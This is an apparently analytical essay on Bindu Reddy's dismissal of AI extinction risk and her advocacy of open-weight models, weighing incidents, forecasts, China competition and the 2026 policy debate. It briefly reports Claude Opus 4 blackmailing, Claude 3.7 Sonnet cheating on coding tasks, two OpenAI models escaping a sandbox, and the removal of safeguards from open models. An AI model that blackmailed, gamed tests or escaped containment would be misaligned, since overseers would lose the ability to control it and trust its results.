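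The two sides also disagree about earlier incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs that AIs have alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and more human than alien. A commenter on the forum thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous for everyone else. That seems right, since Reddy's argument depends on whether capable models will do serious harm, not on whether their motives are human-like.

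Deliberate misuse is easier to establish. State-backed hackers have used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes "no danger whatsoever" untenable, and Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reports that Anthropic has also described attempts to misuse its models. These cases do little to refute the claim about disasters in the interview, since a cyberattack can do great damage without being a step towards extinction.

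OpenAI's March 2024 submission suggests one reason why so little harm has been recorded. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat and found no significant added risk. It acknowledged that users can often remove an open model's safeguards, but thought this had limited consequences at the time because even its own most capable models were not especially risky.

Reddy's supporters can fairly cite that finding. But if limited capabilities kept people safe, the absence of disasters so far becomes less reassuring as models improve, which is close to what warnings of later danger mean. OpenAI itself could not rule out catastrophic risks from more advanced systems, though it was not certain that they were imminent. Its assessment is also a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026.

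Suppose someone starts with the illustrative odds of 2 to 1 in favour of no danger. If they think an escape like the one in 2026 is twice as likely if later danger is real as it would be if there were no danger, their odds become even. If they think it is equally likely either way, their odds should stay at 2 to 1. Twice as likely seems high for an incident with several innocent explanations. The hackers' use of AI should barely change the odds, because they would use it whether or not later danger is real.

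Researchers' own estimates add a little more evidence. Lichtenberg reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Hubinger knows the systems well, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The size of the public reaction is even weaker evidence. Jacob Coxon's resignation post was viewed more than 100 million times, which made the fear familiar, and Lichtenberg notes that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true. The incidents themselves probably contributed to the reaction. Kahn thought that coverage of "rogue AI" episodes and people's own experience with AI agents had prepared the public to listen.

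### Reddy's own forecast

Reddy expects AI to change quickly, which makes its record so far harder to rely on. In the interview, Reddy predicted that AI would automate most white-collar work between 2026 and 2028, and that robots would take over blue-collar work between 2027 and 2030. Reddy also expected teams of 10 to 20 people to supervise AI agents running multi-billion-dollar operations, and open models to match Claude Opus 4.5 within about six months.

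An AI that can do most white-collar work can presumably do much of what a security engineer or an AI researcher does. Reddy welcomes that prospect. SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Bindu Reddy's profile on X* reproduces a December 2024 post in which Reddy warned that without skilled immigrants America would have no "utopia, AGI, and AI-building-AI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Many safety advocates most fear AI that builds better AI, because they think people could lose control of the process.

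If Reddy's forecast is right, models well beyond today's will arrive within about two years, and open versions may follow soon after. The harmless record of GPT-3 and its successors would then be weak evidence of how safe the systems she thinks will matter most will be. A skeptic who expected AI to stay about as capable as it is now could rely on that record much more.

Reddy can consistently believe that AI will become extremely capable and that people will stay in charge of it. In the interview, Reddy promotes some means of control, including Abacus.AI's safety guardrails and the sandboxes in which its agents run. But Reddy never explains why 10 or 20 supervisors would be enough to notice when agents running a business of that size were going wrong. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sandbox, so using one does not guarantee control.

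Reddy does worry about what capable AI will do to society. In May 2025, Reddy posted that "we are not quite prepared" for the coming change, and predicted that college would become obsolete and blue-collar work would pay more than white-collar work. Reddy has also posted about AI's mistakes in war and approved of limits on surveillance.

A person can worry about a government using AI to spy on its citizens, or to choose targets badly, and still think it absurd that AI will wipe out humanity. Ng's 2023 list of real risks similarly included job losses and concentration of power but not extinction. Worries about government misuse are harder to reconcile with a general rule that hypothetical dangers should not hold anyone back. Limits on surveillance are most useful before the abuse happens, and supporting them means accepting some restraint to prevent foreseeable harm. Reddy may think that government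 abuse is much more likely than a loss of control over AI. That would be a reasonable position, but it depends on how likely each danger is, which the absence of past disasters cannot settle.

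## Open models, monopoly and competition with China

Reddy's case for open-weight models is mostly about who will control AI. In the GeekWire interview, she argues that companies running open models control their own costs, data and software, and that open release prevents a monopoly like the one in mobile app stores. She adds that if American labs keep their models closed, developers around the world will build on Chinese models instead.

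### Cost, data and modification

Reddy says a company that relies on closed models is "at the mercy of providers" for prices, terms and strategy. Downloading an open model's weights lets a company keep using them whatever the developer decides later.

Airbnb already runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer for any of this, and keeping the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China.

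The saving is less certain for smaller companies. Towards AI's *TAI #167*, an industry newsletter, argued that companies running models on their own chips often pay more than customers of a large provider, which can keep its chips busy around the clock. Kimi K3 also needs a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about ten of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte chips. A company with modest traffic would probably do better to rent an open model from a host such as Abacus.AI. It would again depend on another company's prices and data handling, but it could switch hosts without changing models.

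Reddy also says that open models let users "truly understand their workings", which is an exaggeration. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says that open weights determine whether people can run a model, but not whether they can trust or improve it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data in the detail that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

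### The comparison with app stores

Apple and Google control how most phone apps reach customers, so they can charge commissions and set terms. Reddy fears that a few AI labs will gain similar power over every business that uses their models. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Kevin Xu and Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, make much the same complaint about a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. They cite Android, Google's open-source phone system, as an example of openness restraining a monopoly.

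Android is an awkward example for Reddy because its open code did not prevent the kind of monopoly she worries about. Google published the code and many phone makers adopted it, which gave customers an alternative to the iPhone. But Google kept control of the main app store, and in 2023 a US jury found that it held an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, expects something similar in AI. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that power is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. A customer whose records and workflows are all in one company's harness will find it hard to leave, even if a free model is just as good. Krikorian advises developers to store accumulated memory in portable formats and to keep a second model ready.

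Open models do put pressure on prices. But Krikorian also reports that they do about a third of the world's AI work and bring in only about 4% of the revenue. Fortune (2026) found that among American businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose modestly, from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Spending figures understate the use of models that people can download for free, but they do show how little revenue open models bring in to fund new ones.

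Somebody else therefore has to pay for training, and usually has a reason to. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open-weight models run on, announced in March 2026 that it would put $26 billion into such models over five years, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In China, state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If this support ends, users can keep the weights they have, but they would have to find their next model elsewhere. Open release makes customers less dependent on the labs but does little to reduce dependence on chipmakers, cloud companies and governments.

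### "The real existential risk"

Reddy told GeekWire that the real existential risk is "falling so far behind in the AI race" that America loses its economic and technological leadership. This changes the meaning of "existential risk", because losing that leadership would hurt Americans, but humanity would survive and the country might recover. The danger of falling behind is also no reason to think extinction unlikely, since both dangers could be real.

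In the interview, Reddy predicts that talented people would move to China, the dollar would weaken as a reserve currency and American markets would suffer. KDnuggets gives a stronger version, in which the dollar loses its reserve status altogether, the stock market collapses and China becomes the sole superpower. Reddy doesn't explain how popular Chinese models would lead to any of this. She also makes the prediction, itself a hypothetical scenario, just after complaining that "hypothetical scenarios" paralyse people.

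Her narrower claim, that developers are building on Chinese models, is well supported. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that Qwen passed 700 million downloads in January 2026. Abacus.AI itself built all three of its new Smaug models on Chinese ones. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Bharath Reddy, 2026) lists prestige, influence and a wish to undercut American labs' revenue among the motives for giving the models away.

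How much power this gives China is less clear. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is a real burden, but it makes a company far less dependent on the model than an app is on the phone operating system it was written for.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares Reddy's fear of Chinese superiority but thinks open release has little to do with it. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Open American models would not stop China from building a secret model and might help it do so, because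 Chinese labs could download them too. Reddy's strategy wins developers but gives up some of America's technical lead, and she doesn't discuss that trade-off.

### The House report on Chinese models

Worry about Chinese models can justify building American open models, restricting Chinese ones, or both. Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published the House report on 20 November 2026. Its twelve recommendations include both a national initiative to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

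The chairmen agree with much of Reddy's diagnosis. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model matches them on price and performance. They compare this to American carriers buying Huawei's telecoms equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

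The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The committees accept that American hosting removes much of the data risk. They still worry that a model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies can rename and adapt it until nobody knows where it came from. Because the training data is secret, a buyer can't rule out such hidden behaviour. That is a good reason to keep the model away from a power grid, but a much weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using it to summarise support calls, so limits on particular uses make more sense than a general ban.

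In her interview, Reddy supports the investment but doesn't ask for restrictions. Abacus.AI would have reason to dislike them, since a federal bar that extended to fine-tunes would cover the Smaug models. Lambert and Xu argue that limiting open models because of China would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones, though this argument is more persuasive against a general ban on open models than against a rule for federal contractors. Private companies have begun to supply an American alternative. In October, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026) reported on Beam, a model for coding and agent tasks that costs less than many competitors.

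### Did open models catch up with Claude Opus 4.5?

Reddy predicted in the interview that open models would likely match Opus 4.5 in six months. The interview dates from about the end of January or start of February 2026, so the six months ended around the start of August.

The prediction almost certainly came true. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Mozilla reports that open models were five points behind the closed leader on 1 September 2026, and that the average gap is eight points, or about four months. Even with a four-month gap, the best open model at the start of August would have been level with the best closed models of April. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 five months earlier, in November 2025.

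The prediction was also fairly safe. Opus 4.5 was already about two months old when Reddy spoke, so open developers had about eight months in total to match it, twice their usual delay.

A single score leaves out much of what Reddy valued in Opus. KDnuggets quotes her as saying that she "flirted with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen for a day" before returning to Opus, so she evidently noticed differences in daily use that a benchmark might miss. The index also doesn't measure the cost of completing a task, which Reddy calls the most important benchmark of 2026, or show how the open models caught up. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. If that explains much of their progress, the gap could widen again once closed labs learn to prevent such harvesting.

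### The case for and against releasing weights

A small gap benefits Abacus.AI's customers, but it also means that a dangerous ability could become freely available a few months after a closed lab develops it. The developer of an open model can't recall the weights, monitor how people use them or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. The House report says removing the safeguards from a recent model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites an American developer's finding that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release only five months earlier. GPT-3 followed a similar pattern, but the Zhipu model is far more capable, and AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn.

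Krikorian replies that the power to revoke access is less useful than it sounds. It exists only in a lab's contract with its customers, and he says that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". That isn't quite true, because OpenAI cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models. But Krikorian is right that most of the labs publishing the strongest open weights are beyond the US government's reach. An American restriction on open models would remove the American ones and leave the Chinese ones in circulation.

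Open-model advocates also argue that outsiders make models safer by studying them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The argument is strong because much safety research involves examining or changing a model's internals, which closed labs rarely let outsiders do.

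Lambert and Xu go further, citing the open-source software saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The analogy is weaker than they suggest, because nobody can read trillions of parameters line by line as programmers read source code. Software also becomes safer because users install the corrected version, whereas an attacker who has a useful copy of a model will keep it.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft, admits that developers can't control weights after release. But it argues that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that wide access will always favour defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years.

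The answer probably differs by field. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, so giving defenders a good coding model may well be worth the risk. Nobody can protect a population from a new virus that fast. Ramaswamy and Perault prefer to ask about "marginal risk", the danger that openness adds beyond what closed models already pose. They cite a US government review that found too little of it to justify restrictions. However, that review considered models from 2024, and the answer could be different for Zhipu's latest model.

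### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models.

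Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the letter, which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 original signatories. OpenAI and Google were not among them, but both joined over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By 3 August the list at Microsoft had passed 270 names, including Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz and Lambert's Interconnects AI. Neither Anthropic nor Abacus.AI is on it, and Abacus.AI's absence is surprising given how often Reddy campaigns for open models.

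Anthropic did stand apart by not signing, but it was not asking for a ban. Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated" one, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American labs from competition without stopping criminals. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. That rule could still be harder on open models, because a tester can give little credit to safeguards that users can remove.

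Signing the letter required little of OpenAI and Google. It asks the government to leave open models alone, which both companies can support while keeping their best models closed. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Reddy among the open-model advocates

Reddy's position is closest to that of Andreessen Horowitz, which also argues for competition and fears Chinese dominance. But while the firm's Ramaswamy and Perault say the government should buy open-source tools, fund research and give start-ups access to shared computing, Reddy, in her interview, asks American labs to "wake up".

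Lambert agrees with Reddy about monopoly, but he and Xu concede that open models nearing the frontier may need watching for security reasons. Reddy does not concede this in the interview. Safety was also central to Jeremy Howard's case for openness when he opposed SB 1047, while Reddy mainly talks about prices, control and national power.

Landay and Krikorian think the choice between open and closed models is too simple, and Reddy partly agrees. She calls herself "not dogmatic", used a closed model for her hardest work and tells businesses to mix the two. But she calls Kimi K2.5 open source because anyone can download it, while Landay would also want to know how Moonshot trained it.
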